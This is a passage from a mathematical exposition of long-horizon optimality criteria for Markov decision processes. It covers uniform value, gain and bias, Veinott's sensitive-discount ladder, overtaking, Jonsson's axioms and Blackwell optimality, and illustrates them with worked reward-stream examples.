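The answer to Mertens's question is yes for some kinds of problem. Li and Venel (2015), in *Recursive games*, studied problems in which there is no reward until the system reaches a final state, which then gives a fixed reward at every step forever. In these problems, if there are countably many states and finitely many actions at each, uniform convergence of the n-step values guarantees a uniform value, even with two opposed players. This result doesn't cover the project agent, because it receives rewards along the way.

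Li and Venel also show that uniform convergence is needed. In their one-player example, the agent waits for x steps and then jumps. With probability 1/2 it receives 1 forever. Otherwise it receives 0 for about x more steps and then −2 forever. An agent that knows its horizon jumps halfway through, so the horizon ends before the penalty starts, and its average tends to 1/4. But after any fixed wait, the long-run average is (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2, so an agent that doesn't know its horizon does best by never jumping.

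### Good at every stopping time

Renault found a sufficient condition for a uniform value by changing what the agent maximises. As in the formula for v*, the agent first gets m steps that don't count. Its score is the lowest of its running averages over the next 1, 2, …, n steps. Let wₘ,ₙ(z) be the best such score from state z. If the set of all functions wₘ,ₙ is precompact, a uniform value exists at every state and equals v*(z).

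Precompactness matters because it bounds the number of uncounted steps. For every tolerance ε there is an M such that, from every state, at most M steps bring the agent to a position from which it can keep its running average above v*(z) − ε up to any n. No such M exists in the speed example. To earn anything at the first counted step, the agent must be inside the strip after m steps, so its speed is at least 1/(4m). It has therefore left the strip for good after 3m steps, and its average over n counted steps is at most about 3m/n, which goes to 0 as n grows with m fixed. The project example has no such M either, because the agent needs projects with longer and longer set-up phases.

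Renault builds a policy out of blocks. The agent needs a block of n counted steps that is good at every stopping time and ends in a state whose limit value is almost as high as at the start. Renault finds one by taking a play that is good at every stopping time up to 2n and cutting it in half. For large n, the first half cannot average much more than v*(z), because no play can. The two halves together average nearly v*(z), so the second half must too. The state at the cut must therefore have a value close to v*(z).

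The agent then joins such blocks end to end. Let α be the total loss it accepts. The first block may lower the limit value by α/2, the second by α/4, and so on, for a total of at most α. Higher precision may require more uncounted steps at the start of the next block, and these steps do count in the real problem. The agent therefore makes each block at least 1/α times as long as the uncounted start of the next block. If the process runs for a long time, the average is at least about (v* − α)/(1 + α) wherever it stops. With v* = 0.5 and α = 0.01, this is 0.485.

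The project agent cannot use this construction. It can make the loss from each new project as small as it likes, but only by choosing larger projects, whose set-up phases are too long for the reserve it has built up.

Renault's condition is not necessary for a uniform value to exist. Suppose the agent has no choices and receives the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, in which each run of ones is one step longer than the last and is followed by an equally long run of zeros. The running average converges to 1/2, so the uniform value is 1/2. But for any n, enough uncounted steps bring the agent to the start of a run of more than n ones, so v* is 1.

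When a problem without randomness has a uniform value, for any starting state and any ε > 0, some rule that depends only on the current state comes within ε of that value. To prove this, Renault starts with a good play and looks for loops in it, meaning stretches between two visits to the same state. If some loop has a high enough average reward, the agent can repeat it forever. If none does, cutting out the loops raises the average and leaves a play that never visits a state twice.

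### Finitely many states

A uniform value exists whenever the state space is compact, the reward is continuous and the transitions are non-expansive, the same three conditions that guaranteed uniform convergence. Under these conditions, a good play from one state can be matched from a nearby state by a play that stays close to it and is nearly as good at every stopping time. Renault uses this result to prove that every MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value, whatever its set of actions. David Blackwell's 1962 work had already established this for finitely many actions.

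The proof replaces the random state with its probability distribution, which changes deterministically once the agent has fixed an action for each state. Applying the same actions to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so the transitions are non-expansive. There are infinitely many distributions over a finite set of states, but they form a compact space.

A problem can have a uniform value that no policy attains. In the earlier example, the agent chooses α at each step. With probability α it reaches a state that gives reward 1 forever, and with probability α² it gets stuck at reward 0 forever. If it always picks the same positive α, it ends up in the good state with probability α/(α + α²) = 1/(1+α), which is about 0.99 for α = 0.01. The uniform value is 1, but the first positive α already carries some risk of getting stuck, so no policy has an expected average reward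 of exactly 1.

A finite MDP also has a uniform value when the agent can't see the state. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, studied an agent that sees only a signal after each step, not the state or its reward. With finitely many states, actions and signals, they showed that for every ε some policy is within ε of optimal both at every sufficiently long horizon and for every γ close enough to 1. One reason this works is that a policy's average rewards from two initial beliefs differ by at most the distance between those beliefs. Renault extended the long-horizon result to arbitrary sets of actions and signals, if the agent may randomise.

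Randomising raises another order-of-limits problem, because a randomised policy that is good for all long horizons does not automatically yield a deterministic one that is. Any randomised policy amounts to drawing a deterministic policy at the start and following it. For each horizon n, at least one policy in the draw does at least as well as the average, but it may be a different policy for each n. Rosenberg and colleagues constructed deterministic policies that are good for all long horizons in the case without signals, where the action depends only on the agent's belief. They left open whether such policies always exist when there are signals.

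A two-state example from their paper shows what a single policy can achieve. A machine is off at first, and the agent can't see whether it is on. One action, "switch", turns the machine on with probability 1/2 and earns nothing. The other, "run", earns 1 if the machine is on. Once on, the machine stays on. If the agent switches ten times and then runs forever, its expected long-run average is 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.999. More switches bring the average as close to 1 as desired, so the uniform value is 1.

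No policy is exactly optimal for every γ close enough to 1. If the agent ever runs and then switches, it would do better to swap the two actions, because the machine is more likely to be on after the switch. A policy that never switches after running must either switch forever or, at some point, start running forever with some chance that the machine is off. Still, the agent can attain a long-run average of exactly 1 by switching at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and running at all others. This works because the chance that the machine is still off and the share of steps spent switching both go to 0.

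### One policy for every discount factor near one

The uniform value has a discounted analogue, which exists when the discounted values converge as γ approaches 1 and, for every ε > 0, one policy is within ε of optimal for every γ close enough to 1. If the uniform value exists, so does the discounted analogue, and the two are equal. This follows from the Hardy–Littlewood inequalities, which imply that, in the limit, a policy's discounted average cannot fall below the lower limit of its plain averages, and the discounted values cannot exceed the limit of the n-step values.

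The converse fails. In 1969 Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman showed how to construct a stream of zeros and ones whose discounted average has a smaller upper limit than its plain average. The stream with blocks of doubling length is an example: the upper limit is about 0.503 for its discounted average and 2/3 for its plain average.

Renault turns such a stream into a decision problem. Let a* be the upper limit of the stream's discounted average as γ approaches 1. The agent starts in a waiting state that gives a reward of a* per step. At any step it can leave permanently and receive the stream from the beginning. A discounting agent does best either to leave at once or to wait forever, so the discounted value is the larger of the stream's discounted average and a*, which converges to a* as γ approaches 1. Waiting forever gives a discounted average of a* for every γ, so this one policy is nearly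 optimal for every γ close to 1.

With the doubling blocks, an agent that knows its horizon can do better. If the horizon falls at the end of a block of ones, leaving at once gives an average of about 2/3. For other horizons, the agent can delay its departure so that the horizon falls at a better point in the stream. The n-step values keep oscillating between about 0.56 and 0.67 as n grows, so they have no limit. An agent that doesn't know its horizon can guarantee only a*, or about 0.503, because after any departure the running average keeps falling back to about 1/3.

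Renault adapted this problem from Flynn's *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (1974). In an example from that paper with countably many states and finitely many actions, a policy is exactly optimal for every γ close enough to 1 but not optimal by a standard average-cost criterion.

Uniform convergence removes the discrepancy. Khlopin (2018), in *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, considers a rule that continues in the same way from each state it reaches, whatever the time. If the n-step values converge uniformly and the rule's shortfall from them goes to zero uniformly over starting states, then the discounted values also converge uniformly and the rule's shortfall from those goes to zero too. The same result holds with the n-step and discounted values swapped. In the waiting problem the discounted values don't converge uniformly, because for every γ some states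 are at the start of a block of zeros far longer than the effective horizon.

### Two players and the speed of convergence

A uniform value requires more in a zero-sum stochastic game than in an MDP. Each player must have a strategy that approximately secures the value at every long horizon, whatever the opponent does, without knowing when the game will end. Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every such game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform value if the players observe the states and payoffs. As Li and Venel recount, the proof uses the fact that the discounted values have bounded variation, meaning that the sizes of all their movements up and down have a finite sum as γ approaches 1. Bewley and Kohlberg's analysis of finite games implies that the variation is bounded.

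The same condition is enough for a single agent with infinitely many states. Renault notes that a uniform value exists if the discounted values converge uniformly and have bounded variation. The project agent has no uniform value even though its discounted values converge uniformly, so those values must have infinite variation.

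## Average reward and the criteria that break its ties

An MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that attains the uniform value exactly and depends only on the current state. Often many policies attain it, and one may earn a million units less in total than another. Distinguishing them requires a finer criterion than the long-run average.

### Gain

A stationary policy chooses its action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Its gain is its long-run average reward per step, the limit of its expected n-step average Aₙ as n grows. This limit always exists in a finite MDP. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, recall that a single stationary policy without randomisation achieves the highest possible gain from every starting state.

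If a policy depends on time, Aₙ may have no limit. For example, an agent that can take 1 or 0 at each step can alternate blocks of 1s and 0s that double in length, so that Aₙ keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The policy's lower gain is the lim inf of Aₙ, here 1/3, and its upper gain is the lim sup, here 2/3. At every sufficiently long horizon, the agent's average is at least the lower gain, up to any small tolerance. It also keeps returning close to the upper gain at favourable horizons.

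In a finite MDP, the best lower gain equals the best upper gain, because no upper gain exceeds the limit of the n-step values and a stationary policy attains that limit. *On the Convergence of the Average Expected Return in Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1974) gives a short proof that this limit equals the limit of the discounted values.

The definition still affects which policies count as optimal. Suppose the agent takes a reward of 1 for 1! step, 0 for the next 2! steps, 1 for the next 3! steps, and so on. Each run is so much longer than everything before it that the average reward keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. This policy ties with taking 1 at every step under the upper gain, but with taking 0 at every step under the lower gain. The lower gain is therefore the safer definition for an agent that doesn't know its horizon.

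With infinitely many states, the best lower gain and the best upper gain can also differ. In Renault's waiting problem, waiting forever gives the best lower gain, about 0.503, while leaving at once gives the best upper gain, 2/3.

Taking the expectation before or after the limit can also give different values. If a fair coin flip decides between the doubling-block stream and the same stream with ones and zeros swapped, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, so the expected average tends to 1/2. But the average in either stream keeps falling back to about 1/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3. For a stationary policy in a finite MDP, all four combinations (lower or upper limit, expectation before or after) agree. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has the same result for a fixed policy in robust MDPs, where an adversary picks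 the transition probabilities within given bounds. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) shows that in some robust MDPs, policies that also depend on time can do strictly better than stationary ones.

### What the gain leaves out

Suppose the best an agent can do is to reach a cycle that gives a reward of 1 per step. One policy goes there directly, and another first spends a million steps without reward. After n steps, the slower policy has averaged 1 − 1,000,000/n, which is 0 at a million steps, 0.9 at ten million and 0.999 at a billion. Both policies have a gain, or long-run average reward, of 1, so they tie.

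Even an unbounded loss can leave the gain unchanged. An agent that collects a reward of 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and 1 at all others loses 20 units in the first million steps, and its loss grows without limit. Its gain is still 1 because the share of zero-reward steps goes to 0.

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, call the criterion "under-selective" for this reason. This can also cause trouble in practice. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give an example with two states. In state x, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave for state z, where it receives 0 forever. Leaving gives a one-off reward of +1 or −1, depending on the version of the problem. Every policy has gain 0 in both versions. A learning algorithm that uses only gain therefore has no basis for leaving in the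 +1 version and staying in the −1 version, so it may incur an avoidable penalty.

### How the structure of the MDP enters

Under a stationary policy in a finite MDP, the agent eventually enters a recurrent class, which is a set of states that it never leaves and whose members it keeps revisiting. States that the agent eventually stops visiting are transient. The time spent in transient states doesn't affect the gain, which depends only on the recurrent class the agent ends up in, or on the mix of classes if it could end up in more than one.

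MDPs differ in how much this depends on the starting state:

- Unichain: every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, so each policy has the same gain from every start.
- Communicating: for any two states, some policy takes the agent from one to the other. A bad policy can still get stuck, but the best gain is the same from every start, because the agent can always travel to the best region first.
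- Weakly communicating: the MDP is communicating except for some states that are transient under every policy. The best gain is again the same everywhere.
- Not weakly communicating: the agent can enter regions that it cannot leave, or leave regions to which it cannot return, and the best gain may depend on the start.

In an example of the last kind, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays in state A and 0 for each step in state B. It can move from A to B but not back. The best gain is 1 from A and 0 from B. Under the average-reward criterion, moving to B is a mistake even if the move itself gives a reward of a million, because no single reward affects the gain.

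If we drop the payment and add a free move from B back to A, the MDP becomes communicating and the best gain is 1 from both states. It is not unichain, because a policy that always stays put has two recurrent classes, with gain 1 from A and 0 from B. If we also remove the option of staying in B, every policy has a single recurrent class and the MDP is unichain.

An MDP is usually called multichain if some stationary policy has more than one recurrent class. Yu and Heidt argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions needs the multichain treatment. Their examples include a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb back up.

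### Bias and the expansion near one

Policies with equal gain can differ in the total reward they collect before they settle down. The bias h(s) of a stationary policy measures this total relative to the policy's own gain. If the expected reward at step t is r̄ₜ and the gain from s is g(s), the bias is the limit of the running sum

Sₜ = (r̄₀ − g(s)) + (r̄₁ − g(s)) + … + (r̄ₜ − g(s)).

When the policy cycles, Sₜ may keep oscillating, and the bias is then the long-run average of Sₜ. The stream 2, 0, 2, 0, … has gain 1, so Sₜ alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the bias is 1/2. If the cycle starts one step later, the stream is 0, 2, 0, 2, … and the bias is −1/2. The policy that wastes a million steps has a bias of −1,000,000.

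Biases are comparable only between policies with the same gain. An agent that receives 10 once and then nothing has gain 0 and bias 10. An agent that receives 1 at every step has gain 1 and bias 0, but its total reward is higher from the eleventh step on.

Discounting separates the two quantities. Let V be the unscaled discounted sum r̄₀ + γr̄₁ + γ²r̄₂ + …. (The scaled sum would not do here, because the factor 1−γ shrinks any finite loss to nothing as γ approaches 1.) We can split each expected reward into the gain and the rest. The gain contributes g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ). For the rest, r̄ₜ − g is the difference Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁, and collecting terms turns the discounted sum into

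(1−γ)(S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …).

This is the discounted average of the running sums. By the Hardy–Littlewood theorem it has the same limit as their plain average, which is the bias. Therefore

V = g/(1−γ) + h + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

For the agent that wastes m steps and then receives 1 forever, V is exactly γᵐ/(1−γ). With m = 1,000,000 and an effective horizon of ten million steps, V is about 9.05 million, and the estimate g/(1−γ) + h gives 9 million. With an effective horizon of only 10,000 steps, V is nearly zero, but the estimate is −990,000. The expansion is useful only when the effective horizon is long compared with the time the policy takes to settle down.

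Zurek and Chen define the optimal bias of a state as the limit of V* − g*/(1−γ) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, where V* is the best discounted sum from that state and g* is the best gain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the MDP is communicating, the optimal biases of two states differ by at most the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the quickest route. This is because an agent in the worse state can travel to the better one, losing at most one unit of reward per step on the way.

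### Why a bias-optimal agent doesn't put things off

In a finite MDP, the best gain and the optimal bias satisfy a pair of nested equations:

g*(s) = the maximum over actions a of the expected g* of the next state,

g*(s) + h*(s) = the maximum of r(s,a) plus the expected h* of the next state,

where the maximum in the bias equation runs only over actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation. The gain equation rules out irreversible mistakes such as moving from A to B. In a weakly communicating MDP, g* is the same everywhere and the gain equation rules out nothing.

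These equations are not enough to find a bias-optimal policy, meaning one with the highest bias among policies with the best gain. In Yu and Heidt's two-state example with a reward of +1 for leaving x, the optimal biases are h*(x) = 1 and h*(z) = 0. Leaving x gives 1 + 0 = 1, and staying gives 0 + 1 = 1 because the agent can still leave at the next step, so both actions satisfy the equations. Yet an agent that always stays, like Hutter's lazy immortal agent, never collects the reward and falls one unit short of the optimal bias at x.

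A further equation deals with this. Among the policies that pass both tests, a bias-optimal one has the highest long-run average of −h*. In the example, staying forever gives −1 and leaving gives 0, so the agent leaves. This works because the bias of a policy that passes both tests equals h* minus the policy's own long-run average of h*. An agent that stays forever remains in a state where h* is 1 but never collects that reward.

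Yu and Heidt's algorithm for learning a nearly bias-optimal policy uses the same idea. It subtracts the estimated gain from each reward, estimates the best discounted sums of these shifted rewards for a γ close to 1, and then maximises the long-run average of the negatives of those sums. In their experiments it collected more reward early on than their algorithm that optimises only gain.

Discounting also prevents endless delay in this example, since a reward of 1 after k steps is worth only γᵏ. It doesn't prevent endless delay in Hutter's example, where the reward grows with the delay. Hordijk found in *Regenerative Markov decision models* that if the agent always returns to one fixed state, the limits of discount-optimal decision rules are bias optimal, even with countably many states.

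### The ladder of d-sensitive criteria

The vanishing terms in the expansion can break further ties. As Dewanto and Gallagher recall, the full expansion in a finite MDP uses the interest rate ρ = (1−γ)/γ:

V = (1+ρ)(g/ρ + h + ρh₁ + ρ²h₂ + …).

The expansion of the discounted sum in ρ is a Laurent series, a power series that may include negative powers, such as the 1/ρ that multiplies the gain. When ρ is small enough, the policy with the larger coefficient in the first term where two policies differ has the higher discounted sum.

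In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned this into a ladder of criteria. A policy π is d-discount optimal, for d = −1, 0, 1, …, if for every other policy π′ and every starting state

the lim inf, as γ → 1, of (V(π) − V(π′))/(1−γ)^d is at least 0.

With d = −1, the difference is multiplied by 1−γ, which leaves only the difference in gain, so the criterion is average-reward optimality. With d = 0, the difference is not scaled, so policies with equal gain are compared by bias. A stationary policy is optimal for d = 0 exactly when its discounted shortfall from V* goes to 0, which is how Zurek and Chen define bias optimality. With d = 1, the difference is divided by 1−γ, so differences that shrink in proportion to 1−γ also count.

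The coefficient h₁, which breaks ties at d = 1, depends on when rewards arrive. Cao and Zhang show that it is minus the sum of the deviations r̄ₜ − g, each multiplied by t+1, so a reward lowers h₁ more the later it arrives. (They number the gain 0 and the bias 1, so h₁ is their second-order bias.) For example, the streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, … both have gain 0 and bias 1. Their discounted sums are 1 and γ, and the difference divided by 1−γ is 1, so the stream with the earlier reward is preferred at d = 1.

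A policy that is optimal at one rung is also optimal at every rung below it, and in a finite MDP the ladder ends. Sladký (1974) explains why in *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*. From the bias on, each coefficient is the previous one multiplied by the same matrix. With r states, at most r of these coefficients can be linearly independent, so a policy that is optimal at rung r is optimal at every higher rung, including the top one, Blackwell optimality.

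### Overtaking

Economists who study growth often compare totals directly, without discounting. Let σₙ be the total reward of a policy over n steps minus that of another policy. The first policy is overtaking optimal if the lim inf of σₙ is at least 0 against every other policy. Its total may fall behind another policy's for a while, but for any ε > 0, the shortfall eventually stays below ε.

This is stricter than bias optimality, and it can leave no optimal policy at all. Suppose an agent chooses once between the streams

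1, −2, 2, −2, 2, … and 0, 0, 0, ….

The cumulative difference is 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Both this sequence and its negative have a lim inf of −1, so neither stream overtakes the other. The alternating stream has the higher total when the number of steps is odd and the lower total when it is even, however long the horizon is.

Average overtaking replaces σₙ with the average of σ₁, σ₂, …, σₙ. For the alternating stream these averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, …, which go to 0, so the two streams tie. The discounted sum of the alternating stream is

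1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = 1 − 2γ/(1+γ) = (1−γ)/(1+γ).

This is positive for every γ, about 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0005 at γ = 0.999, but it tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. The streams therefore tie in gain and in bias. At d = 1, dividing by 1−γ gives 1/(1+γ), which tends to 1/2, so the alternating stream ranks higher.

A small change in reward can reverse this preference. If the initial reward is 0.999 instead of 1, the alternating stream has a bias of −0.001 and loses at d = 0. An agent with γ = 0.99 would still choose it, but one with γ = 0.999 would not.

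Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, uses a related example in which one action gives 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other gives c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The cumulative difference alternates between 2−c and −c, so no policy is overtaking optimal for any c strictly between 0 and 2. Average overtaking uses the mean of these two values, 1−c, and ranks the first stream higher if c is below 1.

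The table applies each criterion to three pairs of options, with c = 1/2 in Jonsson's example.

| Criterion | Direct route, or a million wasted steps first | 2, 0, 2, 0, … or 1/2, 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, −2, 2, −2, … or 0, 0, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (d = −1) | tie | tie | tie |
| Bias, average overtaking (d = 0) | direct route | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | tie |
| d = 1 | direct route | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 1, −2, 2, −2, … |
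| Overtaking | direct route | no ranking | no ranking |

Some economists use a weaker definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy is strictly better in the overtaking sense. Optimal policies then exist more often, but the definition rules out few policies. In Jonsson's example, both actions are optimal under this definition for every c strictly between 0 and 2.

Average overtaking and 0-discount optimality share a row in the table because they are equivalent in finite MDPs, as Steven Lippman proved in 1969. Sladký extended the equivalence to the whole ladder by averaging more than once. For the alternating stream, the differences 1, −1, 1, −1, … have running sums 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which average to 1/2, the same value that discounting gave at d = 1.

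Hordijk and Sladky (1975), in *Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming*, proved the equivalence for countably many states, provided every stationary policy brings the agent back to one fixed state soon enough. In general, average overtaking is stricter than the 0-discount criterion. Suppose the cumulative difference between two streams is 0.51 during the blocks of ones in the doubling-block stream and −0.49 during the blocks of zeros. For γ near 1, the discounted average of this difference stays at about 0.007 or more, but its plain average repeatedly falls to about −0.16. The stream that starts ahead is therefore better by the 0-discount criterion, but average overtaking does not rank the two.

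### Jonsson's axioms

Jonsson asked whether bias optimality is just one tie-breaker among many, or whether reasonable requirements lead to it. The requirements apply to an agent's preferences between streams of expected rewards when the discount rate is zero. There are five basic axioms:

- Monotonicity: if one stream is at least as high at every step and higher at some step, it is strictly better.
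- Equal treatment of times: swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference.
- Consistency with finite horizons: if one stream is strictly better whenever we set all rewards after step n to 0, for every large n, then it is at least as good overall.
- Stationarity: delaying two streams by one step and giving both the same reward at the start does not change their ranking.
- Independence: adding the same stream to both sides does not change their ranking.

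Average reward satisfies all of these axioms except monotonicity, which it fails because raising the reward at one step leaves the gain unchanged. Overtaking and average overtaking satisfy all five. Jonsson proved that if preferences satisfy the five axioms and some stationary policy is at least as good as every other stationary policy, then that policy is average-overtaking optimal among stationary policies.

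The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a policy exists. An optimal policy must be at least as good as every alternative, but a preference can satisfy the axioms and still leave many pairs of streams unranked, as overtaking does. A stricter test for "at least as good" makes it more likely that no policy passes against all the others.

Jonsson's other main results close this gap. One assumes that the agent can compare any two streams that stationary policies generate, and adds a continuity condition. Another needs only monotonicity, independence and a compensation principle, under which an agent is indifferent between a stream and the same stream delayed by one step if it receives the stream's long-run average as compensation for the wait. Under either set of assumptions, the preferences must coincide with average overtaking on the streams that stationary policies generate. A finite MDP then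 always has an optimal stationary policy.

For example, the alternating stream σ = 1, −1, 1, −1, … has average 0, so the agent is indifferent between σ and its delayed version, 0, 1, −1, 1, …. By independence, we can subtract the delayed stream from both, which leaves 1, −2, 2, −2, … and 0, 0, 0, …. Anyone who accepts these axioms must therefore treat these last two streams as equally good.

The higher criteria in the ladder conflict with the axioms. At d = 1, the stream 1, 0, 0, … beats 0, 1, 0, 0, …, so the criterion violates the equal treatment of times. A Blackwell-optimal policy is still average-overtaking optimal, but its extra tie-breaking comes from a slight preference for earlier rewards that remains as γ goes to 1.

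Jonsson could not settle whether the theorem about the five axioms holds in finite MDPs when the agent may also use time-dependent policies. The axioms concern only expected rewards, so they cannot express risk aversion. No explicitly defined preference that satisfies monotonicity and treats all times equally can rank every pair of streams of zeros and ones, so some pairs will remain unranked outside the streams that stationary policies generate.

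### Finite losses over an endless future

The first argument for counting finite losses is monotonicity. If one policy gives the agent more reward than another at some steps and never gives it less, it is hard to see why we should be indifferent between them. Real agents also stop at some point, and a million wasted steps may be an agent's whole lifetime. Preferring the higher bias among policies with equal gain does not lower the long-run average. Jonsson adds that when the rewards stand for the consumption of future generations, fairness concerns have traditionally ruled out both discounting and the average-reward criterion. Discounting gives later generations less weight, and the average gives any finite number of generations no weight.

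One argument for using average reward alone is that any finite loss becomes negligible over an infinite horizon. Average reward also tolerates early mistakes, which helps an agent that has to learn its environment, as long as the mistakes are reversible. Bias is also harder to work with, because an algorithm has to recognise which actions tie exactly in gain, and estimates from data rarely show an exact tie.

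A more serious difficulty is that the ladder counts finite losses only when gains are exactly equal. Suppose one policy has a gain higher by a millionth of a unit per step but loses a million units at the start. Every criterion on the ladder ranks it higher, although it needs 10¹² steps to catch up. If the gains were equal, every criterion from d = 0 up would rank the other policy higher. Someone who objects to the wasted million steps because the agent might not run long enough to make up for them should object here too. Bias optimality doesn't meet that objection, because which policy is better depends on how long the agent will actually run.

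## Blackwell optimality: one policy for every discount factor near one

Blackwell optimality is the strongest of these criteria and has the simplest definition. In a finite MDP, every discount factor γ has a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards from every starting state, but different values of γ may need different policies. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ above some threshold below 1. This definition exchanges the quantifiers, because it requires one policy that is optimal for all γ near 1 rather than an optimal policy for each γ. The definition of the uniform value makes the same exchange for horizons, but it only requires the policy to come close to the best value, whereas Blackwell optimality requires the policy to be exactly optimal.

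David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962 to handle problems without discounting. Ronald Howard had solved the discounted problem in a 1960 book and had also studied the undiscounted case (γ = 1). Blackwell calls the undiscounted case "substantially more difficult" in the abstract of the 1962 paper (reproduced in the online archive Celebratio Mathematica). Blackwell treated it as a limiting case of the discounted problem, an approach that seemed simpler than Howard's.

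### Why such a policy exists

Grand-Clément and Petrik, in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023), set out the standard proof, which fills in the argument for why the discounted values of a finite MDP converge. It starts with a single deterministic stationary policy. Let V(s) be its unscaled discounted sum from state s. Then

V(s) = r(s) + γ × the expected V of the next state.

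This gives one linear equation per state, and Cramer's rule expresses each V(s) as a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so V(s) is a rational function of γ. For example, suppose a policy earns 1 at each step, and after each step rewards stop forever with probability 1/2. Then V = 1 + γV/2, so V = 2/(2−γ).

The next step compares two policies from the same state. The difference between their sums is also a rational function, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values. If the agent above could take a single payment of 1.5 instead, the two sums would cross once, at γ = 2/3. Some pairs cross more often. The stream 4, −13, 10, 0, 0, … has the discounted sum

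4 − 13γ + 10γ² = 10(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8),

so it beats a stream of zeros below γ = 0.5, loses to it between 0.5 and 0.8, and beats it again above 0.8.

Finally, a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024. So there are finitely many crossings, and the last one is at some γ̄ below 1. A policy that is optimal for one γ above γ̄ is optimal for every γ between γ̄ and 1, because another policy could overtake it only if their sums crossed. Policies that randomise or use the history cannot do better, since for each γ some deterministic stationary policy is optimal among all policies.

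The lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* from Brown University argue by contradiction instead. Because there are finitely many policies, at least one must be optimal for infinitely many discount factors approaching 1. If that policy were also suboptimal for infinitely many discount factors approaching 1, another policy would have a higher value from the same state at infinitely many of them. The two policies' values from that state are rational functions of the discount factor, so they would be two different rational functions that cross infinitely often, which is impossible.

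An MDP can have several Blackwell-optimal policies, but Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that these policies all have the same discounted sums at every γ, including values far from 1. The sums are rational functions of γ that agree on an interval near 1, and rational functions that agree at infinitely many points are identical. So there is no point in searching among the Blackwell-optimal policies for one that does better when γ is small.

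### Why it implies the other criteria

A Blackwell optimal policy has a discounted sum of rewards at least as high as any other policy's for every γ close enough to 1. Dividing the difference between the two sums by a power of 1−γ doesn't change its sign, so the policy is also n-discount optimal for every n ≥ −1. In particular, it is average optimal and bias optimal.

The converse fails, since the agent that wastes a million steps is average optimal but not Blackwell optimal. Bias optimality doesn't guarantee Blackwell optimality either. The reward streams 1, −2, 2, −2, … and 0, 0, 0, … have the same bias, but only the first is Blackwell optimal, because its discounted sum is positive for every γ.

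### Infinitely many actions

The proof needs a last crossing, which may not exist if the agent has infinitely many actions. Renault gives a variant of the example in which the agent picks a probability α at each step. In the variant, the agent again starts in a state with reward 0 and picks a number a between 0 and 1/2. It moves with probability a to a state with reward 1 forever, and with probability a² to a state with reward −1 forever. In the original example, the reward in that last state was 0.

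If the agent picks the same a at every step, its discounted value is

γ(a − a²) / (1 − γ + γ(a + a²)).

For γ close to 1, this value falls short of 1 by about 2a + (1−γ)/a. The first term is the loss from ending up in the bad state, which happens with a probability of about a and lowers the agent's reward by 2 per step. The second is the loss from waiting, since the agent needs about 1/a steps to leave, out of an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ). The best a is about √((1−γ)/2), which makes the two terms equal. At γ = 0.9998, this a is about 0.01 and each term is about 0.02, so the value is about 0.96.

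| γ | Best constant a | Value with the best a | Value with a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.091 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.9998 | 0.0099 | 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 0.999998 | 0.0010 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| 0.99999998 | 0.00010 | 0.9996 | 0.980 |

The best a differs for each γ, so no policy is optimal for even two positive discount factors, let alone all those near 1. As γ approaches 1, the best a tends to 0 and the value tends to 1. But an agent that picks a = 0 never leaves the starting state and earns nothing.

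Each constant a still has a value function that is rational in γ, and any two of these functions cross at most once. The functions for a = 0.01 and a = 0.001 cross near γ = 0.99998, and those for a = 0.01 and a = 0.0001 cross near γ = 0.999998. Smaller values of a give crossings ever closer to γ = 1, so there is no last crossing.

### Near-optimal for every discount factor close to one

Much of the result still holds under a weaker criterion. For a tolerance ε > 0, a policy is ε-Blackwell optimal if its scaled discounted sum is within ε of the discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. In the example, always picking a = 0.01 gives a long-run average of (1−a)/(1+a), or about 0.98. This policy is within 0.02 of optimal for every γ from 0.9992 up, and smaller values of a meet smaller tolerances.

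Every MDP with finitely many states has a uniform value, so it also has an ε-Blackwell-optimal policy for each ε. The policy may have to depend on ε, as it does here because any positive a carries some risk of the bad state. But in the example of the machine that may be off, the same policy, which switches less and less often, works for every ε. Rosenberg and colleagues left open whether finite problems with a hidden state always have such a policy.

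A policy that is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε can still lose a finite amount of reward. The tolerance applies to the scaled sum, so the agent that wastes a million steps also meets the criterion for every ε. The weaker criterion therefore guarantees an optimal long-run average but, unlike Blackwell optimality, does not rule out finite losses that leave the average unchanged.

### Infinitely many states

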